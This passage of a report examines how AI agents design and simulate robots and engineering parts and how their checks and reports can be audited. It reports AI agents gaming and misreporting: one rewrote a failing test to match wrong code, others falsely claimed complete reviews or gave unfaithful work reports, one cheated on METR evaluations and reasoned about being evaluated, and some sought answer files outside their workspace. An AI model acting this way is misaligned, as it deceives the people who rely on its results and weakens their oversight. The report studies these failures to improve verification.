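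The team did not build the designs that failed in simulation, so the trials provide little evidence about good designs that the simulator rejects. The four robots that had to attempt all ten obstacles provide some, because people tested them even on the obstacles they had failed in simulation. They crossed 5, 3, 6 and 5 obstacles in simulation, and 6, 2, 5 and 6 in reality. One robot crossed the gap with a drop in reality after failing it in simulation, where it had passed the normal run and failed only when its commands were 50 milliseconds late. Some rejected designs may therefore work, particularly if the simulated test is stricter than the real one.

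A larger omission is that the team did not physically test the optimised designs as a group. After the main tasks, the agents had to make their robots as light or as fast as possible, with 50 simulations for each goal. These two tasks used 11,689 of the 16,427 simulations. Depending on the agent, the typical lightest robot had 52% to 70% of the original mass, and the typical fastest one took 22% to 58% of the original time. The agents made robots lighter by removing structure that the obstacle did not seem to need, much as engineers at Sleipner left out steel where the calculated load was low. The false-pass rate for the optimised designs may well be higher than 34%, because the search pushed them closer to the point where they stop working.

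### Redesign after a filmed failure

Eighteen of the robots that passed in simulation at levels 1 and 2 failed on the real course. For each failure, the team opened a new session with the agent that had designed the robot and gave the agent the videos and a tool for comparing them with the simulation. Before it could simulate anything, the agent had to write a record of the failure that included at least five timed events for each try, at least three differences between the real and simulated runs, and whether it judged the fault to lie in the design, the simulator or the robot's construction.

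The agent could then make limited corrections to its own copy of the simulator. It could change two parameters, add one and alter up to 150 lines of code. An automatic check accepted the correction only if the failed robot now failed in simulation, as it had in the video, and the correction did not mention that robot or course. The agent could also give a range for any value it could not work out from the video, such as motor torque.

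Any redesign had to pass the normal simulated test and then at least three of five further runs. In these runs, the program drew the uncertain parameters from the agent's ranges and varied the speed and torque of the motors. This applies domain randomisation to a design, although five runs is a weak filter, because a design that passes only half of such runs has an even chance of passing at least three.

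Opus 5.5 designed a robot with spoked wheels for the level-2 bumps. The robot climbed the bumps in simulation, but on the real course its wheels spun against a ridge. After watching the video, the agent lowered the simulated friction between hard plastic and the bumps from 0.39 to 0.30, and the simulated robot then got stuck in the same way. The agent replaced the wheels with "whegs", rotating legs that work partly like wheels, and drove them through a worm gear. The new robot crossed the bumps in both simulation and reality. GPT-6.1 Sol noticed that the simulated wheels of its rope robot touched the rope at their outer edge, while the real ones touched it at the bottom of a groove.

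Of the 18 failed robots, 13 crossed after one redesign, four failed again, and for one the agent found no redesign that passed the simulated tests. The redesigns raised the share of working robots at levels 1 and 2 from 73% to 93%. The agent did not redesign the 11 robots that failed at level 3, where false passes were most common.

When a robot failed partway across, the agents usually replaced its mechanism, and all seven robots with a new mechanism crossed. When a robot barely started, they usually adjusted the existing machine, and five of the seven adjusted robots crossed. These counts include a redesign of the robot that the pass rates leave out.

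The videos may have helped less than the rise to 93% suggests. Thirteen of the 18 redesigns crossed, or 72%, which is almost exactly the share of first designs that crossed at these levels. Second designs that passed in simulation might have crossed nearly as often even if the agents had seen no videos. But the tasks where the first design failed were probably harder than average, so the videos may still have helped. To settle this, the team would have needed a comparison group of agents that redesigned without the videos.

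The experiment also did not separate the effect of correcting the simulator from the effect of watching the failure. The automatic check was easy to satisfy because many changes can make one robot fail. Lower friction, a weaker motor or a looser joint might all stop the same wheel. Nobody tested the corrections against the other filmed runs, so a correction could fix one case and make the simulator worse for others. The team retested each redesign on the course where the original had failed. The 93% therefore measures how well agents recover from a known failure, and is weak evidence of how their next new design would perform.

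Opus 5.5 proposed and judged the changes when it fitted the simulator, and an automatic check accepted or rejected the later corrections. People built every robot and decided from the videos whether it had crossed, so the physical results do not depend on any agent's assessment of its own work. If Opus 5.5 had fitted the simulator badly, more of the robots that passed in simulation would probably have failed on the physical course, where people would have seen it.

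These rates apply to small, slow robots made from standard parts. The team lost less than two hours and perhaps a few broken joints to each false pass, so it was practical to build every design that passed. That would not be practical for developers of a stent or an aircraft part, who also cannot use the 34% figure to estimate how often their own simulator passes a bad design.

### Three continuum robots

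In *Bridging Language and Physics*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom over the parts but built far fewer of the resulting designs. They worked on continuum robots, which are flexible arms or fingers that bend when motors pull on cables called tendons. The agents, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, chose the shape of each segment, the joints and the path of the tendons. The model almost never produced a stable robot when asked for a complete simulation file in one step, so a program tested each design in MuJoCo and reported the faults to the agents.

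The agents made 15 designs for each of 14 tasks. A reinforcement learning program then trained a controller for each design in the same way. Of the finished designs, 96.2% were valid, meaning the simulation ran without failing and the robot was a plausible continuum robot. The share of designs that completed their task in simulation averaged 26.7%, and ranged from 79% for pushing a button to zero for brushing a wall with controlled force.

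Chen and colleagues picked three high-performing designs, printed and assembled them, and ran them on the same tasks. One caught a moving object by curling into a spiral, one gripped with three fingers, and one closed six twisting fingers around small, delicate objects. The real robots completed the tasks and moved much as they had in simulation. The comparison is visual, with no physical success rates or measured errors. Even if all three runs count as successes, they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. The choice of designs also helped the physical robots succeed, since all three tasks had a large base with room for the motors.

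Other designs that did well in simulation could not be built. A simulated tendon can run straight through another part of the body, while a real cable has to go around it. Simulated motors could deliver great force without taking up space, adding weight or overheating. These designs never reach a physical test, so a false-pass rate based only on finished robots leaves them out. If an agent can invent its own parts, a fair count of false passes has to include them. RoboBuilder's agents had less opportunity to produce unbuildable designs, because they could use only real motors and parts in stock, and a program checked the joints and wiring before each simulation.

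## Studies of agents that set up and check their own simulations

In the robot trials, people built each machine and decided whether it had crossed the course. Most simulated designs never get such a test. If a design agent also writes the simulation set-up, or even the solver, the agent itself runs the first, and possibly only, check on the result. Several studies from 2026 measured how good such checks are by comparing the agents' work with reference solutions, hand calculations or an expert's reading of the code.

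### Silent errors

An error that stops the solver wastes time, but the agent gets a message and can try again. After a silent error, the simulation finishes with plausible but wrong results. Park, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, illustrate the difference with the time step in a simulation of moving atoms. The program repeatedly calculates the force on every atom and moves the atoms forward by one time step. Suppose the user asks for steps of 2 femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second). If the agent sets 10 femtoseconds, the simulation crashes at once. If it sets 3, the run finishes but returns wrong thermodynamic results. A step of 1 femtosecond is also a mistake, but it only makes the run slower.

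In practice, Park and colleagues found silent errors that were less obvious than a wrong number. In a thermal conductivity calculation, their agent often left out a setting the program needs to calculate heat flow. The input was still valid, so the program accepted it and would have returned a conductivity anyway.

A solver reports success when its equations balance, even if they describe the wrong problem. If an agent enters the load on a bracket as 50 N instead of 500 N, the program calculates a peak stress of 10 MPa instead of 100 MPa and gives no warning. A finished run therefore rules out only the errors that the program can detect, and someone has to check for the others.

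### Writing a simulation and writing tests for it

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) measured whether language models can write correct finite element code and whether they can write tests that tell correct code from wrong code. They gave 15 models 17 tasks, such as calculating how metal behaves once it deforms permanently, how a thin plate bends or how a solid block vibrates. Each task specified the equations, inputs and outputs in detail. Every model had five attempts per task and could not run anything before answering. An attempt succeeded only if the code matched a reference program on every test input.

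In separate trials, the models wrote tests for the same tasks. A test counted only if it accepted the reference program and rejected every deliberately faulty program assigned to it.

| Model | Correct code | Tests that counted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.1% | 49.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 82.4% | 53.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1% | 74.3% |

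The two columns use different scales, so 82.4% and 82.6% do not mean that Astra is equally good at writing code and writing tests. But the models clearly rank differently on the two tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the most correct code of all 15 models and came eighth at writing tests, while Luna, which got barely half of the code right, came third. On the plate-bending problem, Fable wrote correct code in all ten attempts in which it had the formulas for a single block of the mesh, but none of its tests for that problem counted.

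A test can fail to count because it accepts a faulty program, or because its expected answer is wrong and it rejects a correct one. An agent that trusts the second kind of test may try to fix code that was already correct.

### Success once and success every time

Hamdi and colleagues then let six of the models run and revise their code before submitting it, using two agent setups. In the simpler one, SimpleAgent, the agent could only run Python code and submit, and it could not submit until its latest run had ended without an error message. The other, OpenHands, is a general coding agent with access to files, a command line and the internet.

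They scored the results in two ways. Pass@3 is the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds, and Pass³ is the chance that all three succeed. If c of n attempts at a task succeeded, the estimates are

Pass@3 = 1 − C(n − c, 3) / C(n, 3) and Pass³ = C(c, 3) / C(n, 3),

where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to pick three attempts out of n. Suppose three of five attempts at a task succeed. There are ten ways to pick three of the five. Every pick contains at least one success, because there are only two failures, so Pass@3 is 100%. Only one pick consists entirely of successes, so Pass³ is 10%. Five attempts give a rough estimate: a model that truly succeeds 60% of the time would have a Pass@3 of 94% and a Pass³ of 22%.

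Averaged over the 17 tasks, Claude Opus 5 reached a Pass@3 of 96.5% with SimpleAgent, but a Pass³ of only 77.1%. Without running its code, it scored 90.6% and 65.9%, so being able to run code improved both. Luna's Pass@3 also rose with SimpleAgent, from 70.6% to 80.6%, but its Pass³ stayed at about 38%. No model had a Pass³ above 78.8%, with or without SimpleAgent.

Pass@3 is of little use unless someone can recognise the correct program among the three candidates, and an agent that can rely only on its own tests may pick the wrong one.

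### Wrong programs that agents had checked

The six models made 1,020 attempts in the two arrangements. In 94 of them, the agent ran out of time or computing budget or never submitted anything. Of the 926 programs that agents submitted, 249 (27%) were wrong, although the agent had run some kind of check in all 249 cases.

Hamdi and colleagues had three language models examine each of the 249 records and label the weaknesses in the agent's checks. A record could have more than one label. The three models' labels matched completely for 104 records, and a fourth model determined the labels for the other 145.

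| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 failures |
|---|---|
| Tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| Tests relied on general properties that wrong code can also have | 70.3% |
| Tests shared an error with the code | 28.5% |
| The agent changed a test, or its reading of the result, to accommodate a discrepancy | 12.0% |
| The agent changed the code after testing it | 6.0% |
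| Tests were too lenient to catch a real error | 4.4% |

The two most common weaknesses occurred together in 55% of the failures, and one task illustrates both. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its program for vibrating solids only on a cube aligned with the coordinate axes. For such a cube, several terms in the geometry calculation are zero, so mistakes in those terms have no effect. The program then failed on a mesh of distorted blocks. On the same task, GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, checked that its stiffness matrix was symmetric and that the solid could move as a whole without being strained. Its program passed these checks, which are necessary but not sufficient for correct code, and also failed on the distorted mesh.

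Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, made the same error in its code and its tests when asked to calculate the stress in a metal that gets stronger as it deforms. The agent misinterpreted one of the material parameters, and used that misinterpretation both to write the program and to calculate the answers its tests expected. The program passed all of the agent's tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

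Such a mistake can change the result so little that it still looks right. Suppose the bracket's steel yields at 250 MPa and its hardening parameter is 20,000 MPa. If the parameter means the rise in stress per unit of *permanent* strain, stretching the steel by another 1% after it yields brings the stress to 432 MPa. An agent that takes it as the rise per unit of *total* strain gets 450 MPa. Tests based on the same misreading would also use 450 MPa as the expected value, so they would not reveal the error, however many were run.

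In another run, the task concerned a metal that yields sooner when the load reverses. Kimi K3 started with a correct test, and the code failed it. The agent left the code unchanged and replaced the test's expected stress with a calculation that matched the code's wrong output. The revised test passed, but the program failed three of the five benchmark checks. This is worse than having no test, because the agent removed evidence of the error.

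The last two weaknesses in the table are rarer and easier to prevent. In one run, Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was supposed to calculate, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In another, it changed a formula after its tests had passed and submitted the new version untested. Fourteen of the 15 late changes came from SimpleAgent, which checked that the last run had ended without an error but not that the agent had submitted the same code it ran. A developer could fix that by having SimpleAgent itself submit the tested file.

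These percentages are shares of the failures, not of all runs. Nobody labelled the checks behind the 677 correct programs, and many of them may have covered just as little, so the 73.1% doesn't show how much poor coverage raises the chance of failure. Of the 926 submitted programs, 71 (about 8%) were wrong and had tests that shared an error with the code. Language models assigned the labels and may have misjudged some cases. The benchmark tests only verification, so a program that passes could still fail validation.

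### A novice's model of a graphene reactor

The agents in the finite element study had a detailed specification of which equations to use. In *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026), the AI assistants had to choose the equations and settings themselves. A researcher trained in electrical engineering, with no background in fluid mechanics, used two assistants to simulate a reactor that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. In the reactor, methane flows with other gases through a hot tube, and some of the methane's carbon settles on copper foil.

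The assistants were OpenAI's GPT-5.4, later GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They wrote input files for MOOSE, an open-source finite element program. When the researcher asked for the whole model in one prompt, no simulation converged. The researcher then built it in six stages, from temperature alone to the full model with flow and chemistry. The researcher did this twice, once with physics instructions taken from the literature and once without.

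Without those instructions, both assistants chose the wrong equation for how the gas carries methane. Let Y be methane's share of the gas by mass, **u** the velocity and ρ the density. The flow term should be ∇·(ρ**u**Y), which keeps track of the mass of methane. The assistants used ∇·(**u**Y), which leaves out the density. Written out, that is

∇·(**u**Y) = **u**·∇Y + Y ∇·**u**.

The last term is zero if the fluid keeps its volume, as water nearly does. In this reactor, the gas heats up from 300 to 1,273 kelvin (K) and expands about fourfold, so the term acts as a loss of methane wherever the gas expands. The simulation converged, and the methane dipped by less than 1% around the copper, where a real reaction would use it up. When the model effectively removed the flow term to suppress this dip, the methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value across much of the heated zone. Someone who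 did not know what to expect could mistake either result for the effect of a chemical reaction.

Someone who doesn't know the equation can still detect the error by switching off the surface reaction. Nothing then consumes methane, so its share of the gas should be the same everywhere. With the corrected equation, methane's share at the inlet and outlet differed by less than 0.01% in this test.

The second error came in the third stage, when GPT set the speed of the gas at the inlet to 14.6 metres per second instead of 3.45. The researcher found it 13 prompts later, in the sixth stage. The third stage's test required the gas in the middle of the tube to move at twice the inlet speed. This checks the shape of the flow, so a simulation in which the gas moves four times too fast still passes.

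The gas supply is 100.5 cubic centimetres per minute at standard conditions. At 300 K and the reactor's pressure, about a 950th of atmospheric pressure, this becomes about 1.75 litres per second. Dividing that by the tube's cross-section of 5.07 square centimetres gives the correct speed, 3.45 metres per second. The same calculation at the furnace's temperature of 1,273 K gives 14.6 metres per second, so the wrong number may well be the speed of the gas in the furnace.

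The third problem arose with Claude, even though it had the instructions from the literature. The simulation has to calculate θ, the share of the copper that graphene covers. Growth should slow as free copper runs out, so the growth rate needs a factor of (1 − θ), which Claude's first version left out. Later versions had other errors: a fixed methane concentration instead of the local one, a mistake in units, and an inverted density formula. In the last of these versions, graphene covered 98.5% of the copper in half a second, about 200 times too fast.

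When the researcher questioned the results, Claude defended each version by pointing to the reactor's small Damköhler number, which compares the speed of the reaction with the speed at which the flow supplies the reactants. A small number means that the reaction should barely change the methane in the gas, and the simulation matched this. When questioned further, Claude gave more detailed versions of the argument but corrected nothing. The argument was reasonable physics, and the corrected model also shows almost no change in the methane. But it was useless as a check because it fitted the three wrong models as well as the correct one. The researcher found the errors by going through the equations, units and code term by term.

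The case covers one novice working on one problem, and the person who ran the sessions also classified the failures. The models are older than most of those in the finite element study, and the final simulations use reaction rates that nobody has fitted to measurements from this reactor. The case is good evidence that an assistant can defend a wrong simulation through several rounds of questions, but it doesn't show how often that happens or how an expert would have fared with the same tools.

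### Set-ups that answer a different question

A set-up can also be physically sound and still simulate something other than what the user asked for. Starostina and colleagues used a set-up written by people for their stent optimisation, but separately tested six language models that wrote their own. Five mostly succeeded, while the weakest accepted set-ups that measured something other than what was requested and reported success.

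In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) build this distinction into a system that simulates underground carbon dioxide storage. One group of checks tests whether the result is physically consistent, for example whether the increase in stored carbon dioxide equals the amount injected. Another tests whether the simulation matches the request, for example in the injection rate and the stopping time. In their tests, some simulations pass the physics checks but differ from the request or from reference results. If an agent assigns one rock layer's permeability to another layer, the increase in stored carbon dioxide still equals the amount injected.

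They also describe a repair that went wrong during development. A language model rewrote an entire input file to remove some warnings and deleted the event that drove the solver. The warnings disappeared, but the simulator exited without calculating any time steps. Their system now limits repairs of an existing input file to small edits, and ordinary code checks that the required parts remain after each edit.

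### Remedies

The failures led Hamdi and colleagues to try splitting the work between two agents. The coder writes the program from a specification. The tester gets the same specification and a compiled copy of the program, which it can run but not read, and never sees the coder's conversation. The tester writes its own tests, keeps them from one version to the next, and sends written comments and the names of the failed tests to the coder. Only the tester can submit the program.

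With GPT-6 Astra as the coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, Pass@3 was 97.6% and Pass³ was 88.8%, the highest scores in the study. With the roles reversed, they were 91.8% and 84.7%. In one reversed run, the task was to calculate large deformations of a rubber-like material. Fable's first program reproduced a known solution for uniform stretching almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and meshes, and 7 of its 15 tests failed. Fable corrected one formula, but four tests still failed. Astra then shifted the whole edge of the material sideways by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one did not, which led Fable to find a second wrong formula. The third version passed all 27 tests that Astra had written by then and the benchmark's own checks.

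Hamdi and colleagues call this experiment exploratory, and the size of the gain is uncertain. They did not run Astra or Fable as a single agent that could test and revise its own code. They compared the results only with code that the two models wrote without running anything, for which Pass³ was 68.8% and 79.4%. Part of the improvement may therefore come from running the code, which also raised Pass³ for four of the six models in SimpleAgent. Testers also approved 16 wrong programs out of 170.

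Park and colleagues used a committee of critics, which are separate calls to a language model that review an agent's input or results and vote on whether to accept them. The critics had access to the program's manual. In the thermal conductivity task, they spotted the missing setting, and the share of correct inputs rose from 72% to 95%. In 30 complete simulations of how lithium moves through a battery liquid, the full system made silent errors in 4, compared with 12 of 30 for a single agent with the same tools and instructions. The critics may account for only part of this difference, because the single agent was not tuned to do its best and the full system differed from it in other ways.

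Chiang and He recommend fixing a numerical criterion before each stage of a simulation, so that neither the user nor the assistant can choose a standard after seeing the result. This would have stopped Kimi K3 from rewriting its test. But the inlet speed passed a criterion that the researcher had fixed in advance, because the criterion tested the wrong property. The criterion may also have been wrong for the final model. In a round tube, the speed in the middle is twice the average, but in a flat two-dimensional channel like the one in the final simulations, it is only 1.5 times the average. Chiang and He's later criteria, such as the test without a surface reaction, would have caught the known errors, but nobody has yet shown that these criteria catch errors in a new problem.

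Conservation checks, like the energy calculation for Feldt's landing aircraft, take little effort and need no reference solution. However, Claude's model that covered the copper 200 times too fast had a nearly perfect mass balance. A mass balance compares amounts and does not test how fast the reaction should run, so even a gas that enters four times too fast conserves mass. Estimating the expected time would have been more useful here. Dividing the number of sites on the copper by the rate at which carbon arrives gives on the order of 100 seconds, compared with half a second in the simulation.

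*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) gives such checks to a separate "Skeptic" agent, which tries to prove each finished simulation wrong. The main example is grain growth in hot copper, where large crystal grains absorb small ones. The Skeptic checks that the simulation starts with the requested number of grains, that the number never rises, and that one divided by the number of grains increases linearly over time, as theory predicts. The system wrote valid input files for all 25 benchmark tasks. In 19 of them the simulation finished and the grains grew, and 15 of those also followed the predicted law and passed the Skeptic's checks. Checking only that the runs finished and looked plausible would have let the other four through.

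A simulation can pass these tests and still be wrong, because most of them check general properties like those that misled agents in the finite element study. If the input made the grain boundaries move ten times too easily, the grains would grow ten times too fast, but the line could be just as straight and the sceptic would accept the run. Recovering a known input is a stricter test. Manna and colleagues set the activation energy, which controls how strongly growth depends on temperature, to 0.230 electronvolts and then calculated it from the simulated growth. Four simulations gave 0.296, which is 29% too high. A thousand simulations, with a correction for the limited number of grains, gave 0.228.

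Taverniers and colleagues leave much of the checking to ordinary code, which applies the same rule every time, regardless of any argument against the result. The code can check, for example, that the injection rate in the input file matches the one requested, but it covers only the properties that someone thought to include. A language model also extracts the requested values from the user's description, so if it misreads one, the simulation and the check could both use the wrong value.

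### The independence of a second AI checker

In this report, an independent check is one that does not depend on the checked agent for its method, data or operator. A second AI agent partly meets this definition. Hamdi and colleagues' tester could not copy an assumption from the coder's program or conversation because it saw neither. But both agents worked from the same specification, and language models learn from much the same textbooks and code, so the two agents may misunderstand the same things.

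The task-by-task results show how much this matters. Two of the 17 tasks require the model to write the formulas for the Specht triangle, a type of block for simulating thin plates, without any help. All 15 models found these formulas hard, and only 4 of 75 attempts to write them in a single response succeeded. Counting both role assignments, Astra and Fable submitted this many wrong programs:

| Tasks | Single response, no testing | With a separate tester |
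|---|---|---|
| Two tasks that require the Specht formulas | 15 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| The other 15 tasks | 11 of 150 | 1 of 150 |

With the tester, almost all the errors disappeared on the tasks that at least one of the models usually solved, but the total did not change on the two tasks that were hard for both. The overall score averages over all the tasks, so this difference isn't visible in its improvement.

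The testers' earlier scores did not predict their errors either. In the separate test-writing trials, both models' tests for the Specht formulas had accepted the correct program and rejected every deliberately faulty one. But as testers, the models approved eight wrong versions out of ten. Faults that people plant in a program may be easier to catch than those a model makes when it doesn't know the formula.

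In the single-response results, Astra failed in 17.6% of its attempts and Fable in 12.9%. If these failures were unrelated, both models would fail on the same task about 2.3% of the time. Multiplying their failure rates task by task gives an average of 6.6%, almost three times as high, which suggests that their errors overlap. Nearly all of the overlap comes from the two Specht tasks. These figures are imprecise because they rest on five attempts per task.

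Using models from different companies does not remove the problem, since Astra comes from OpenAI and Fable from Anthropic. In the graphene study, GPT and Claude both used the Damköhler argument to explain wrong results. GPT's simulation showed no reaction because of a faulty density formula, and GPT attributed this to slow chemistry. Claude used the argument for a surface that filled up in half a second. If the researcher had asked either assistant to review the other's explanation, it might well have agreed.

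A checker is more independent when it uses a separate source of information. Park and colleagues' critics compared the input with the program's manual, and in the finite element study the researchers supplied the reference programs. The agent must also be unable to reach the answers. In preliminary runs with OpenHands, agents tried to find the reference programs outside their workspace, so Hamdi and colleagues had to isolate the agents before starting the study. For a part that will be built, the separate source can be a hand calculation, a published test case or a measurement, as long as someone other than the agent chooses it and reviews how the agent used it.

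## Auditing test runs that an agent directs and reports

A measurement on a real part can expose an error that two simulations share, but a design agent may also control the measurement. In an automated laboratory, it can choose the specimens, start the testing machine, read the data file and write the report. The person who decides whether to build the part may then have only the agent's report as evidence that the part passed.

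### What an auditor has to establish

Suppose an agent reports that its bracket carried 500 N in ten tests out of ten and never sagged more than 1 mm. An auditor would need to confirm five things:

| What has to be true | Record that would show it | Who controls the record |
|---|---|---|
| The tests took place | Timed force and movement readings saved by the testing machine | The laboratory, if the agent cannot write to the machine's storage |
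| The specimens had the reported design | The design file, specimen numbers, weights and photographs | The agent has the file, and the workshop that made the parts has the rest |
| The conditions were as reported | Calibration certificates, mounting photographs and temperature log, or the solver's input file for a simulation | Laboratory staff, or often the agent for a simulation |
| The report covers every run | The machine's run counter or the solver's job list, and the number of specimens made | Whoever operates the machine or the computers |
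| The verdict follows from the data | The raw readings, the scoring script and the dated pass criterion | Often the agent, which may have written the script |

In a simulation-only study, all five records may be files that the agent can edit. An engineer can prevent this by having a separate account run the solver and copy every input and output to storage that the agent can read but not change. For physical tests, counting the specimens helps. If the workshop made 14 brackets and the report covers ten, someone has to explain what happened to the other four.

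### How agents' reports compare with their records

Agents often misreport what they did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models by asking them to review sets of files, such as the code of a payment service or a collection of proofs, and to report how they had done it. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent falsely claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap.

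The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed more, 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and designed them to demand thorough reading, so the rates may be lower on easier work.

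*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the sessions' records and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In one of the cases it collected, an agent reported that it had repaired a database's start-up. The agent had changed the code, but its new routine skipped every command it was supposed to run, which the user discovered by restarting the server. A log of the agent's edits would have confirmed that it changed the code, but not that the repair worked.

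Scientific papers written by agents are closer to engineering test reports. For the benchmark *Into the Unknown* (2026), nine agents each wrote 15 papers about experiments they had run in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because the agent claimed work it had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

The agents did not necessarily invent their results. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of these papers by hand and found 53 results without proper support. Only six of the 53 were missing from the agent's files. The other 47 were there but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one paper reported that a method increased the number of operations in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but in the agent's files 1.57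 was the time in seconds that one step took.

Searching the files for each reported number does little to catch such errors. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' samples, this check accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. They wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with its label in the files. People agreed with 78 of its 85 certifications. But the program certified only about a third of the numbers that people could trace, so an uncertified number may still be correct and needs a closer look.

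A report can also leave out runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Owen, InnovationEval, in which agents trained many nearly identical models and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents disclosed this only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained after correcting for the improper selection. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, and an auditor who saw only the submitted runs would not notice it.

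Even with complete records, the verdict can depend on how they are scored. In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids.

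METR's standard rule counts those attempts as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, and leaving them out gives 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). The model's behaviour is the same in all three calculations. METR considers none of the results robust, but it could at least publish all three because it had run the tests itself.

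METR was not fully independent either. OpenAI provided access to the model under a confidentiality agreement and had to approve the post before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but advises readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### A-Lab's disputed materials

A-Lab is an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Its robots mix and heat powders, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks helps identify the crystal. Software interprets the pattern, decides whether the synthesis worked and adjusts the recipe if it did not.

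*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues, 2023), published in *Nature*, reported that in 17 days A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted, according to the magazine Chemistry World (2024). Soon after publication, Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, publicly questioned the analysis. He then joined Leslie Schoop of Princeton University to examine it in full.

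In March 2024, Leeman, Liu and colleagues published *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*. They found errors in 35 of the 36 syntheses that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. In 18 cases, the calculated diffraction pattern fitted the measured one very badly. In 24, the predicted crystal had different metals in separate, regular positions, but the A-Lab team had no evidence that it had made this crystal rather than a known one in which the metals are mixed at random. For example, the predicted form of one magnesium nickel oxide should produce a peak near 21 degrees, but the measured pattern has no such peak, which fits the known, mixed form.

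Leeman and colleagues could check all this from the diffraction plots and crystal structure files in the paper's supplement. They did not have the original measurements, so they used software to read points off the plots. The software had trouble recognising the measured points, so they reconstructed them by adding the plotted error to the plotted fit. They also found from the structure files that in eight cases the team had fitted a different structure from the one predicted. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered data were worse than the originals, but outsiders could not have checked the results at all if the supplement had contained only a list of successes.

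Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, had already replied to Palgrave in December 2023, posting additional data that he argued confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. He agreed that a person could do a better analysis, but wrote that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2026) published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, more than two years after the original paper. They explain that by "new" they meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper's title no longer includes the word "novel". The team also reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers examined this work. They uphold 36 of the platform's 40 reported successes, a count that includes partial ones, and call the other four inconclusive. They removed one more compound because the training data had included it by mistake.

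The correction withdraws the claim of novelty, but the two groups still disagree about what many of the powders contained. They disagree on the last line of the auditor's table, whether the verdict follows from the data, which software had judged. Nobody disputes that the robots ran the experiments.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

A test can satisfy every line of that table and still mislead if its conditions differ from normal use. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American emissions limits in the laboratory. Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), engineers at West Virginia University, tested three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments, in a study commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation. Two were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the limit allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according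 to the university's news service (WVU Today, *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles*, 2015).

Some difference between road and laboratory results is normal. Dan Carder, a member of the research team, said that a factor of three or four would not have been surprising. WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) reports that the team also measured the cars in a laboratory with the same portable equipment. A difference between instruments therefore could not explain the gap.

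The cause was software that detected the official test. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned the emissions controls fully on only during testing, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In its violation notice, quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the agency wrote that the software's inputs "precisely track the parameters of the federal test procedure". The agency issued the notice on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the engineers' report. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) put the award for the road study at only about $69,000, a little over a third of the budget they had proposed.

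A design search can produce a similar result without intent to deceive. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, came to depend on a single chip. An AI model may also behave differently when it recognises an evaluation, and METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment.

### Audit methods compared

Each audit method detects some of these problems and misses others:

| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss | Main cost |
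|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol fixed in advance | A pass criterion changed after the results came in | A criterion that measures the wrong property | An engineer's time before testing |
| Complete logs | Omitted runs, tests that never happened, numbers from the wrong run | False entries, if the agent can edit the log | Storage and reading time |
| Instruments outside the agent's control | Invented or altered readings | The wrong specimen, or one mounted badly | Separate equipment and calibration |
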